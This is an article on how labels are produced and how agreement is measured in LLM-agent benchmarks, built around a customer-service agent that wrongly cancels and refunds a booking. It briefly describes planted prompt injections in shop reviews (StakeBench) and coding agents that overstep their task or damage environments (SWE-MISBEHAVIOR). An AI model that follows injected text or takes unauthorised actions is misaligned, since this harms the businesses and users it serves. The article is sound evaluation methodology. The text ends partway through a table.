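# Annotator diversity and label validity in benchmarks of LLM agent behaviour

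## Where the labels in agent benchmarks come from

A benchmark of LLM agents is a fixed set of tasks and a method for judging how well an agent did on each one. An agent here is a language model that acts in several steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or a database. Each run produces a trajectory, which is the full record of the task, the agent's messages and actions, and what the environment returned. An annotator, who may be a person or a model, then judges that record and assigns a label, such as "success", "unsafe" or "first mistake at step 4". When researchers report that an agent completes 49% of its tasks, they mean that 49% of the tasks were labelled as successes.

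The annotators are often few: a handful of graduate students, the benchmark's own authors, or a single prompted language model. This raises two doubts, which people tend to treat as one. Other annotators might have labelled the same runs differently, and even labels that everyone would agree on might not measure what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Take an airline that uses an agent for customer service. A customer asks it to cancel a booking and refund the fare. The airline's policy forbids refunds on this type of ticket later than 24 hours after purchase, and the customer bought it two days ago. The agent opens the booking, misreads the purchase date, tells the customer that a refund is possible, cancels the booking and confirms. (The bare case, an agent cancelling a booking that the policy protects, comes from a study of how τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, evaluates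 its runs; the details here are invented.)

### What a label can be about

Whether this run went well depends on what the annotator is judging. To label the outcome, an annotator compares the final state with the correct one. The run fails because the booking should still exist and does not, although the customer, who wanted it cancelled, would disagree. The run also fails on policy compliance. It does better on process, since the agent opened the right record and used the right tools but misread one date. On harm, the airline lost a fare and the customer benefited. Annotators can also judge where the run went wrong, and careful people may disagree about whether that was the misread date, the promise to the customer, or the cancellation, which was the first step to change the airline's records.

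Some benchmarks have separate labels for such questions. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic agent runs, labels each run safe or unsafe. An unsafe run gets three further labels: the source of the risk, the way the agent failed, and the resulting harm. For the booking, the harm is financial, and the source is the agent's own error, unless the customer lied about the date. The type of failure is harder to label, because the annotator must choose one of 14 categories and at least three fit: flawed reasoning, deviation from a procedure, and an action without proper confirmation or authority. Three graduate students who labelled 50 of the unsafe runs matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on source and on harm, but only 67.3% on the type of failure. The people, the runs and the guideline were the same, so the difference comes from the question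 and how similar its possible answers are.

Separate labels also catch runs that a single label would misdescribe. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the reviews and product data of a simulated web shop. For each run of their benchmark, StakeBench, they recorded whether the attack achieved its aim, whether the user's shopping task suffered, and whether the agent behaved erratically, for example by looping. Some attacks succeeded without disrupting the shopping task, and a label for task completion alone would have counted those runs as successes.

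### Who or what supplies the label

The cheapest labels come from a program. Before any agent runs, somebody writes down the state the database should end up in, called the gold end state. After the run, a script compares this with the actual state. For the booking, the gold end state is "still active", so the script fails the run because the booking is no longer active. The script has no access to the conversation, so it would pass an agent that left the booking alone but told the customer it was cancelled.

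*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that work from images in simulated phone apps, scores the same runs in two ways. One score measures how close the final state of the apps is to the expected one, from 0 to 1. The other is a pass or fail from an LLM judge, a language model that researchers prompt to label trajectories in place of a person. The judge's five criteria include following instructions in detail and causing no side effects. Among runs with a state score of at least 0.8, the judge failed 52% of those by GPT-5.4 and 48% of those by Claude 4.5 Opus. Part of this disagreement comes from partial credit, because a run with one wrong field can still score 0.8. A strict comparison of the states would catch some of these errors, but it would not catch a false statement to the user.

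A hand-written checking program also covers only one task, and it is useless for recorded runs whose environment no longer exists (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *OSReward*).

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls rule-based checkers "reliable by construction" for the tasks they support. That is right in the strict sense of "reliable", because the same end state always produces the same verdict. This consistency makes the tests look objective, but a person decided which end state was right. Suppose the airline's policy makes an exception for customers with travel insurance, and whoever wrote the test overlooked it. The script will then always fail agents that read the policy correctly.

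In MM-ToolSandBox, a language model wrote the tasks and the expected end states, and a second model tried to solve each task with the answers in hand. Three experts then reviewed the 300 scenarios that survived automatic filtering. They corrected about 50 and threw out 42, nearly a third in total. Each expert reviewed a different 100 scenarios, so only one expert checked each gold end state in the final set of 258. For *iOSWorld*, a benchmark of phone agents, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code write the tasks and the scoring criteria, and then had people carry out every task by hand. They had to correct 44 of 175 candidates. Some tasks asked for flights on routes that did not exist, and some criteria referred to app states that nobody could reach. Trying a task exposes mistakes like these, but it doesn't expose a debatable reading of a refund policy, because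 the task runs smoothly under either reading.

People who label trajectories can assess behaviour that a state check ignores, but they differ in the knowledge and assumptions they bring. Benchmark authors know what each task was meant to test, which helps with obscure cases but makes their labels less reliable where the task fails to test it. In ATBench, members of the author team reviewed labels that existed before the trajectories. The generating program first picked a risk and an intended outcome, then produced a run to match. Five reviewers, all graduate students working on agent safety, went through all 1,000 runs and changed 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 165 of the finer labels. The small number of changed verdicts may mean that the generator worked well. It may also mean that the reviewers saw little reason to object because they already had a label in front of them and shared the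 generator designers' idea of "unsafe". Li and colleagues describe the audit as a correction pass, not a study of agreement, and it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Recruited experts and students are at least partly outsiders to the tasks, because their expertise is usually in agents. The three experts in MM-ToolSandBox design and develop tool-calling agents, and the six annotators in OSReward are computer-science graduate students who know computer-using agents well. This background doesn't give them the expertise in airline refunds needed to judge the booking run.

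Crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs through online platforms, could supply a much larger and more varied pool, but they typically know only what the guideline and the labelling page contain. Labelling is also expensive because trajectories take a long time to read. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours labelling and reviewing 1,128 runs, or about 43 minutes per run in total. The 2026 papers discussed here that describe their annotators list authors, graduate students and agent researchers.

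An LLM judge works from what its prompt contains, which varies greatly between designs. Wang and colleagues compared six designs on runs by phone agents. One receives the last screenshot and a list of the elements on it, another receives every screenshot with the agent's taps marked, and a third works mainly from text. For the simplest judge, built on GPT-5-mini, replacing the last screenshot with 48 spread over the run raised accuracy against human labels from 83.8% to 90.8%. Three other models gained less. In the booking run, the last screen would show a polite confirmation of a refund, but a judge would also need the policy and the purchase date to label the violation.

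### From guideline to score

Most teams that use human labels follow roughly the same steps, and OSReward is the most fully documented example.

The first step is a guideline that defines the question and settles edge cases in advance. OSReward's guideline counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the environment. An agent that refused the airline's customer on a lucky guess, without opening the booking, would fail under that rule but pass an end-state check. Neither verdict is a mistake, because the two procedures define success differently.

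Before labelling, annotators usually calibrate by practising on shared cases and comparing notes until they read the guideline in the same way. In OSReward they instead spent time using the apps themselves. Skipping calibration may lower agreement. In iOSWorld, people agreed with the LLM judge on 89% of 128 runs by one agent but on only 75% of 32 runs by another, and Jang and colleagues cite the second batch's lack of calibration and small size as reasons. The agent differed too, so the effect of calibration alone is unknown. Calibration also raises agreement whether or not the shared reading of the guideline is a good one.

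The annotators label runs without seeing one another's answers. In OSReward, three of the six annotators judged each run and wrote down their reasons. All three gave the same verdict on 75% of the 1,128 runs.

The other 282 runs went to adjudication, the step for resolving conflicting labels. Two senior reviewers discussed each contested run and decided its label together. The review also removed 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019. Other teams adjudicate differently. Ma and colleagues took the majority of three labels, Li and colleagues brought in a third reviewer, and in the phone-agent benchmark the annotators talked until they agreed on a label. In a case like the booking, if two annotators mark a violation and a third finds the policy ambiguous, a majority vote records a violation and drops the third opinion. In a discussion, the third annotator might persuade the other two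 or simply give in.

This process produces the reference label, which the benchmark then treats as correct. Papers often call it "ground truth" or "gold", which slightly overstates its reliability. When Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 runs to assemble a harder subset, they found 18 with wrong labels. They had picked those runs for difficulty, so the error rate of nearly 5% may not hold for the rest.

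The last step is to compute the score. In some benchmarks, this is the share of runs labelled "success". Others test a judge and score it by the share of its verdicts that match the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, a judge that got the case right is marked wrong.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

A labelling procedure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated, whether by the same annotators on another day or by different ones. If five annotators read the booking run separately and all mark a violation, the procedure was reliable on that run.

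Validity is the extent to which a label measures what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Suppose a benchmark is meant to measure policy compliance, but its guideline is so loosely worded that all five annotators mark whether the customer left satisfied. Their labels will not be valid, even if they all agree.

Random error comes from slips that vary from run to run. For example, a tired annotator overlooks the purchase date in one run and judges another too harshly. These errors partly cancel when averaged over many runs, and a second annotator will catch many of them.

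Systematic bias pushes labels in one direction, as when annotators habitually forgive an agent that sounds apologetic. More runs do not reduce this bias. A second annotator helps only if they do not share the habit, so the make-up of the annotator pool matters.

The judge in MM-ToolSandBox, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was consistent but stricter than the expert labellers. Over three passes through the same trajectories, the success rates it produced stayed within two percentage points of each other. On 100 runs that three experts also labelled, it passed 34, while the majority of the experts passed 44. Ma and colleagues therefore advise reading their published success rates as a lower bound.

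### Six benchmarks from 2026

The table lists who labelled what in six benchmarks. These are examples, not a survey, so they cannot show how common each arrangement is.

| Benchmark | Where the published labels come from | People involved | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, Li and colleagues | Generating program, corrected by reviewers | 5 graduate students from the author team | 2 reviews of every run, a third if they differ |
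| iOSWorld, Jang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 annotators, background not reported | 1 by the judge; 1 by a person on 128 runs |
| MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3 experts on tool-calling agents | 1 by the judge; 3 by people on 100 runs |
| OSReward, Sun and colleagues | Annotators and senior reviewers | 6 computer-science graduate students, 3 senior reviewers | 3 on every run |
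| MobileJudgeBench, Wang and colleagues | Annotators | 9 graduate students | 2 to 4 on every run |
| StakeBench, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Human annotators checked a random half of 3,168 runs | 1 by the judge on each of three questions |

In iOSWorld, MM-ToolSandBox and StakeBench the published scores rest on the verdicts of one model, and people only checked a sample of them. In their main checks they agreed with the model on 86% to 91% of the labels. Raw percentages like these include agreement by luck, which chance-corrected coefficients such as kappa try to remove. In the other three benchmarks human judgement enters every label, and the largest pool has nine people in it. Graduate students make up most of the pools whose members the papers describe. (AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of web-agent runs, belongs to the discussion of who the annotators are.)

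The last column needs some care because a project with several annotators may still have only one human label per run. The four people who checked iOSWorld graded 47, 28, 27 and 26 runs. These add up to the 128 runs checked, so each run had a single human reader. The annotators' agreement with the judge ranged from 83% to 96%. Since no two of them labelled the same run, nobody can tell whether that range comes from differences between the annotators or from some of them getting harder runs.

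## Measuring agreement between annotators

Researchers can measure agreement only where at least two annotators have labelled the same items independently. An item can be a whole run, one step or one action. The human checks in iOSWorld had no such overlap.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) collected overlapping labels in *AURA-Eval*. Their benchmark cuts off recorded agent runs at a risky moment and has a model write the next thought and action. A panel of LLM judges then labels that action safe or unsafe. To check the panel, the team had three annotators from a pool of six label each of 84 actions without seeing the panel's verdicts. The annotators agreed unanimously on 70 actions and split two to one on the other 14.

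The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs of labels that match. With three annotators, all three pairs match on a unanimous item, but only one matches on a split item. Raw agreement for the 70 unanimous and 14 split items here is therefore (70 + 14 × 1/3) / 84 = 0.889. Counting only unanimous items would give 70 out of 84, or 83%, for the same labels, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless the paper explains what it counts.

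Shang and colleagues give a second figure for these labels, 0.759. This is Krippendorff's alpha, one of several coefficients that correct for luck.

### Correcting for luck

Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of runs "safe" without reading any of them. They will both say "safe" on about 81% of the runs and both say "unsafe" on about 1%, so they agree 82% of the time while knowing nothing. Chance-corrected coefficients measure how far annotators exceed a baseline of this kind. Most of them have the same form:

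(A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the raw agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate E.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement between two annotators who both label every item. It calculates the agreement expected by chance, E, from each annotator's own label frequencies. If one marks a share *a* of the items "unsafe" and the other a share *b*, then E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). In a made-up example from *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, two raters agree on 75 of 100 items. One uses the first label 55 times and the other 40 times. E is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.51.

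Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two annotators. Every item needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different items. The calculation pools all the labels, and if a share *p* of them are "unsafe" and the rest are "safe", the agreement expected by chance is E = p² + (1 − p)².

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − D/Dₑ, where D is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. With two possible labels and no missing data, it is almost equal to Fleiss' kappa. Its advantage is that it also works when some items have fewer labels than others or when the labels form a scale.

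Gwet's AC1 treats chance agreement differently. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), Gwet assumes that annotators agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. With two labels, a guess produces a match half the time. How often annotators guess can't be observed, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the labels, as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels divide equally and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Multiplying this by one half gives the expected chance agreement, E = 2p(1 − p). With Q possible labels, E is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of them, divided by Q − 1.

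| Coefficient | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales | E for two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two, both labelling every item | Incomplete items drop out | In a weighted version | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| Fleiss' kappa | A fixed number per item | Not in the standard form | No | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | Almost the same as for Fleiss' kappa |
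| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | In an extension called AC2 | 2p(1 − p) |

The choice of agreement coefficient makes little difference for AURA-Eval's 84 actions. An alpha of 0.759 implies that 90 of the 252 individual labels were the less common label, presumably "unsafe". With those frequencies, Fleiss' kappa is 0.758 and AC1 is 0.795.

### When one label is rare

The label frequencies can change while the annotators' agreement stays the same. This would happen if all 70 unanimous actions were labelled "safe" and each of the 14 split actions had only one "unsafe" label.

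| | AURA-Eval's labels | Same agreement, rare "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and split items | 70 and 14 | 70 and 14 |
| Rarer label | 90 of 252 | 14 of 252 |
| Raw agreement | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.758 | −0.059 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.759 | −0.055 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.795 | 0.876 |
| Agreement on the rarer label | 84% | 0% |

Fleiss' kappa drops sharply because expected chance agreement is so high. When 94% of labels are "safe", two labels drawn at random match 89.5% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators' labels did. AC1 rises because it treats such lopsided labels as evidence that annotators rarely guessed, so its expected chance agreement, E, is only 0.105.

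The last row of the table shows how often, when one annotator labelled an action "unsafe", another annotator of the same action did too. This never happens in the altered data, even though the annotators agree 89% of the time overall. A majority vote would make every reference label "safe".

Harmful actions are often rare, so this problem is common in benchmarks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) had three experts review an LLM's annotations of 25 agent traces. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.067 because the label "correct" was so common. The paper therefore also reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets E to the value it would have if every label were equally likely.

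Low values can also have other causes. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, compared three LLM judges with the majority label of three people on 200 runs. For damage to the computing environment and for excessive use of resources, every kappa lay between −0.02 and 0.01. Do and colleagues mostly attribute this to the rarity of these violations. But two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored only 0.08 and −0.01 on whether the agent had read the right files. Failure to read the right files was common, appearing in 22% to 33% of code-generation runs for every agent tested, and Gemini-3-Flash reached 0.85 on the same question. Rarity cannot explain that gap, so the other two judges must have had another problem. Disagreements also clustered in runs with very long logs, which suggests that the judges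 lost track of what had happened, and missing rare violations in such runs is a real defect in a judge regardless of its kappa.

These figures also depend on how the sample was chosen. Shang and colleagues chose their 84 actions to cover both labels, which keeps alpha from falling sharply. They also included 46 on which their five LLM judges disagreed, and these borderline cases probably lowered agreement among the human annotators. A random sample of the same agents' actions could therefore give a quite different alpha.

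### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. The first is the one above, where high agreement comes with a low kappa because one label dominates. The second is that two annotators with different standards, who favour opposite labels, can get a higher kappa than two who favour the same label. Suppose two annotators agree on 60% of items. If both mark 70% of items "safe", Cohen's kappa is 0.05. If one marks 70% "safe" and the other only 30%, kappa is 0.31, because they would agree less often by chance.

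Gwet argues that the first paradox is a fault in the coefficient. In one of his examples, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what anyone would expect from such raters.

He also argues more generally that a coefficient meant to describe annotators' skill should not change much when their skill stays the same and only the share of unsafe actions changes. Two annotators who each judge 95% of safe actions and 95% of unsafe actions correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 90.5% of items however common unsafe actions are. Yet kappa is 0.81 if half the actions are unsafe and 0.25 if only 2% are. AC1 stays high, at 0.81 and 0.89 respectively.

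However, a benchmark's users may care about whether they can trust an "unsafe" label, as well as about the annotators' skill. In 1,000 actions of which 20 are unsafe, one of these annotators would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 49 safe ones, so only 28% of the "unsafe" labels would be right. The kappa of 0.25 reflects this problem better than the AC1 of 0.89.

Vach and Gerke (2023) make the most direct criticism of AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent annotators with the same label frequencies will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. As a result, AC1 can approach 1 even when the annotators' labels are unrelated. In their example, two annotators each label 90% of items positive and never label the same item negative. They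 agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible with those frequencies. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

Gwet also showed that AC1 comes closer than kappa to the "true" agreement. Vach and Gerke reply that he defined this true value within his own model of guessing, so the result is unsurprising. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use.

Advocates of AC1 and of kappa are partly answering different questions. AC1 makes sense if annotators are certain about most items and guess on a few. Kappa measures whether one annotator's label helps to predict another's. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, likewise concluded that choosing properly between such coefficients requires considering how the labels were produced.

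For safety benchmarks, kappa's critics are right that a low value does not prove the annotators careless, because a sample with three unsafe actions is little evidence of whether anyone can recognise them. But a high AC1 is weak reassurance, since annotators can reach it by agreeing on the easy, harmless majority. Agreement on the rare unsafe label is more direct evidence of whether annotators can recognise unsafe actions than either coefficient. If the sample contains too few unsafe actions to estimate that agreement, the remedy is to label more of them, because switching coefficients adds no information about them.

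### Scores on a scale

So far every mismatch has counted the same. On a scale from 0 to 3, however, a disagreement between 2 and 3 is milder than one between 0 and 3. Krippendorff's alpha can account for this by assigning a distance to each pair of labels. With squared distances, for example, a gap of three points weighs nine times as much as a gap of one. Weighted kappa and AC2 work similarly.

A common shortcut is to count scores within one point of each other as agreement. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure alongside exact agreement. The benchmark tests whether agents carry out permitted tasks that look risky and refuse forbidden ones that look routine. An LLM judge gives each run two scores from 0 to 3, one for helpfulness and one for the safety of its tool calls, and a score of 2 or more is a pass. People also scored some of these runs, and more than one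 person independently scored each of 128 groups of runs.

| Agreement between people | Exact | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| Tool-call risk | 91.5% | 91.7% |

The annotators' helpfulness scores were within one point of each other in 68.2% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 62.5% expected if two people chose among the four scores at random. In the other 31.8%, the scores differed by two or three points. With a pass mark of 2, a gap that large always means that one annotator passed the agent and the other failed it. The true rate of disagreement over passing is probably higher, because a 1 and a 2 also fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. Yang and colleagues defend the one-point tolerance on the grounds that neighbouring scores often differ in severity and not in the underlying decision, which is reasonable for a 2 and a 3 but not for a 1 and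 a 2.

For tool-call risk, by contrast, exact agreement is high and the one-point tolerance adds almost nothing, so when annotators disagreed, they nearly always differed by more than one point. Even here, chance may account for much of the 91.5% agreement, and the percentages alone cannot show how much. If annotators gave the top score to 96% of runs, they would agree about 92% of the time without looking at the runs.

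Some of the contrast probably comes from the questions annotators were asked. They score tool-call risk by looking at which calls the agent made, but to score helpfulness they have to judge what it should have done. Refusing a forbidden task, for example, can earn the top score for helpfulness. As with ATBench's finer labels, agreement depends on the question, and a single figure for a whole benchmark doesn't show this variation.

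People also scored within one point of the LLM judge more often (91.0% of comparisons on helpfulness) than within one point of each other. The two rates are hard to compare because they come from different sets of runs. Still, when people differ this much on helpfulness, 91.0% agreement with the judge is poor evidence that the judge's scores are right.

### Small samples

Agreement studies are usually small because labelling is slow, and kappa is unstable in small samples. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared how one person and one LLM annotator labelled the kinds of behaviour in each of 56 steps from eight runs. Kappa was 0.11 for grounding, 0.14 for reasoning, 0.22 for planning and 0.43 for retrieval. It was undefined for learning because neither annotator used that label.

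The highest of these values, 0.43 for retrieval, depends on only a few steps. The person marked retrieval on 11 steps and the model on five, and a kappa of 0.43 means that both marked it on four of the same steps. Kappa would be 0.29 if they had shared three steps and 0.57 if they had shared five. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.74, which is still too narrow because the formula treats the 56 steps as independent, although they come from only eight runs.

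AURA-Eval's 0.759 is firmer but still uncertain. A rough calculation that holds the label frequencies fixed gives an interval of 0.64 to 0.87.

According to Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, the variance formula that researchers and packages such as SPSS commonly use for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals. A safer approach is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples items with replacement and recomputes the coefficient each time. Related items have to be resampled together, as Yang and colleagues did for their agreement percentages by resampling whole families of four matched tasks.

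All these intervals describe how the result might change with other items but the *same* annotators. It could change more with different annotators. Gwet points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) that earlier variance formulas accounted for the choice of items but not the choice of raters. A narrow interval from three graduate students therefore does not show how three airline employees would label the same runs.

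### Words for numbers

Many papers translate their coefficient into a word, using bands that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, though they thought them useful as a guide. The bands don't depend on how common each label is or how serious a wrong label would be. Agreement between the hypothetical annotators who are right 95% of the time would be rated "almost perfect" on a balanced sample and "fair" when 2% of actions are unsafe.

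Applying the bands to AC1 is harder to justify, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565, which counts as "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which counts as "substantial". Vach and Gerke say that researchers should not use the bands for AC1.

Researchers still use verbal bands to interpret agreement coefficients. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events and objects in video, reports an AC1 of 0.879 for its quality checks and calls this "substantial to near-perfect agreement". For its surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If the checkers chose between two labels, acceptable or not, Fleiss' kappa for those videos would be only about 0.1 to 0.3, which is "slight" or "fair" in the same bands.

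Krippendorff's cut-off for alpha is 0.667, the minimum for tentative conclusions, but this is also a convention. Whether 0.7 is high enough depends on what the labels are for. It may be enough to show that one agent is far safer than another, but useless for ranking two agents whose scores differ by two points.

### Agreement after discussion

Every coefficient here assumes that annotators worked separately. When they settle every label by discussion, as in the phone-agent benchmark by Wang and colleagues, agreement on the final labels is 100% by design and doesn't measure their reliability, though the discussion may well have improved the labels.

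Saving the first, independent labels and calculating agreement from those avoids this problem. Shang and colleagues took this approach. Reviewers settled the unresolved cases afterwards, and the team recorded the final labels separately from the individual ones.

Dropping difficult items has a similar effect to discussion. Shang and colleagues kept all 84 action-safety items, but they dropped seven of 84 from a second question, on the type of action the agent took, because the scenario was ambiguous or several labels were defensible. Raw agreement on the remaining 77 was 78%. Including the seven would have lowered it to 72% if the annotators had disagreed on all of them. Removing ambiguous items can be right for the benchmark, but the published agreement then describes an easier set of items than the annotators labelled.

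### What a paper should report

The most useful thing a paper can print is a table showing, for each question, how many items received each combination of labels. If a paper reported that annotators were unanimous on 70 items and split on 14, and how many items in each group were labelled mostly "unsafe", readers could compute every coefficient above and the agreement on the rare label. The free package irrCAC calculates most of these coefficients from such data, so there is little reason to report only the most flattering one.

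Papers should also report agreement separately for each question. In AURA-Eval, Shang and colleagues give alphas for three questions: how clearly the model recognised the risk (0.512), what type of action it took (0.729) and whether the action was safe (0.759). They also give an overall alpha of 0.742 and note that it exceeds 0.667, but the average of the three alphas, weighted by number of items, is 0.666. The overall figure is higher because it appears to pool all the labels in one calculation, which underestimates chance agreement by treating "unsafe" as a possible answer to the question about action type. The separate values are the ones to use, and Shang and colleagues base their main claims on the two questions with higher agreement.

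Readers can compare agreement among people with agreement between people and an LLM judge only if both are measured with the same coefficient. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which uses LLM judges to grade agents' goals, plans and actions, reports an average alpha of 0.73 between its judges and people on one set of runs. It reports agreement among the people as a raw rate of 0.70. Alpha corrects for chance agreement but a raw rate does not, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the judges match people as well as people match each other.

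In AURA-Eval, the most common verdict of five LLM judges matched the human reference label on 66 of the 84 actions (78.6%). If the judges used "unsafe" about as often as the people did, this corresponds to a kappa of around 0.5, which can be roughly compared with 0.76 among the people. The benchmark's published scores come from a smaller panel of three LLM judges, so the human alpha measures agreement on the labels used to check those scores, not the reliability of the scores themselves.

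Readers also need to know how the team chose the items, whether annotators labelled them before any discussion, how many items the team dropped and how wide the interval is. If a scale has a pass mark, readers need the agreement on pass or fail too, because that decision enters the score.

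## Reliable labels that are not valid

Labels can be reliable without being valid, as when annotators who should judge policy compliance all mark whether the customer left satisfied. Psychologists met this problem early because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which a score can be interpreted as a measure of it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) say in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that researchers have to investigate it whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured. In one of their examples, a researcher tests whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid by checking against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid for straightening a desk blotter, which is no better evidence than counting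 dots. If the two measures disagree, either could be wrong, or the idea of rigidity could be badly formulated. The same is true when another measure disagrees with the human reference labels in an agent benchmark.

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A database check can be good evidence that a booking still exists but poor evidence that the agent followed the airline's policy. Messick names two main threats to validity. A measure may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it may respond to something unrelated (construct-irrelevant variance), which can itself be perfectly reliable.

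*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes reliable but invalid labels in a system of several cooperating agents. The researchers meant to count false claims by the agents, but their LLM judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. This happened more often in some set-ups than in others, which biased the comparison between them. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the same way.

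Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat reliability and validity as regions on one scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring something, and validity is agreement between very different ways. Two runs of the same judge are nearly identical methods, so agreement between them is mainly evidence of reliability. Agreement between a database check and a person who reads the conversation is much better evidence of validity.

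LLM judges often do well on reliability but not on validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) edited texts in ways that should or should not change a verdict. Judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the edit was irrelevant, but only 0.319 for changing it when the edit mattered. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the more consistent of two small judges matched human ratings less well. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models and found that judges with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers influenced the verdict.

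### Four ways to score the same runs

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested how much such differences matter for agents. The study used τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks three times under each of four safeguard settings, which gave 2,160 runs. Four automatic evaluators scored every run.

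| Evaluator | What it uses | When a run passes |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | The answer key's final database state and required actions | The run matches the key |
| LLM judge | The conversation and tool calls | GPT-4.1 mini judges it a success |
| LLM judge with policy | The same, plus the policy document | GPT-4.1 mini judges it a success |
| Write check | Whether the key expects any change to the data, and whether one occurred | Both answers are the same |

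The write check, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, is deliberately crude. It tests only whether there should have been a change, regardless of what the change was.

The earlier booking example comes from one of the airline runs, in which the agent made a forbidden cancellation. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the LLM judge passed the run. Native scoring failed it. The write check recorded a change where the answer key expected none.

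To find out which verdicts were right, two people labelled 120 of the runs, answering three yes-or-no questions about each:

- **Task correctness:** did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse or redirect an illegitimate one?
- **Policy compliance:** did the agent avoid breaking the policy?
- **Commitment correctness:** was the agent right to change the data, or to leave it alone?

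An agent that obtains proper confirmation but changes the wrong item passes on policy and fails on task and commitment. The annotators saw the policy, the conversation and the changes to the database, but not the answer key or any evaluator's verdict.

### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

The LLM judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, but failed only 17 of the 1,153 that it passed.

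The judge passed about 96% of the runs. Passing every run would have matched native scoring 53.4% of the time, so the judge barely improved on that, and Cohen's kappa between the judge and native scoring is only about 0.07. The judge was consistent, however, with a kappa of roughly 0.8 between its two verdicts.

The human labels for task correctness suggest that native scoring was much more accurate. The figures below are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

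| Evaluator | Matched people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Share of failed tasks that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 16% |
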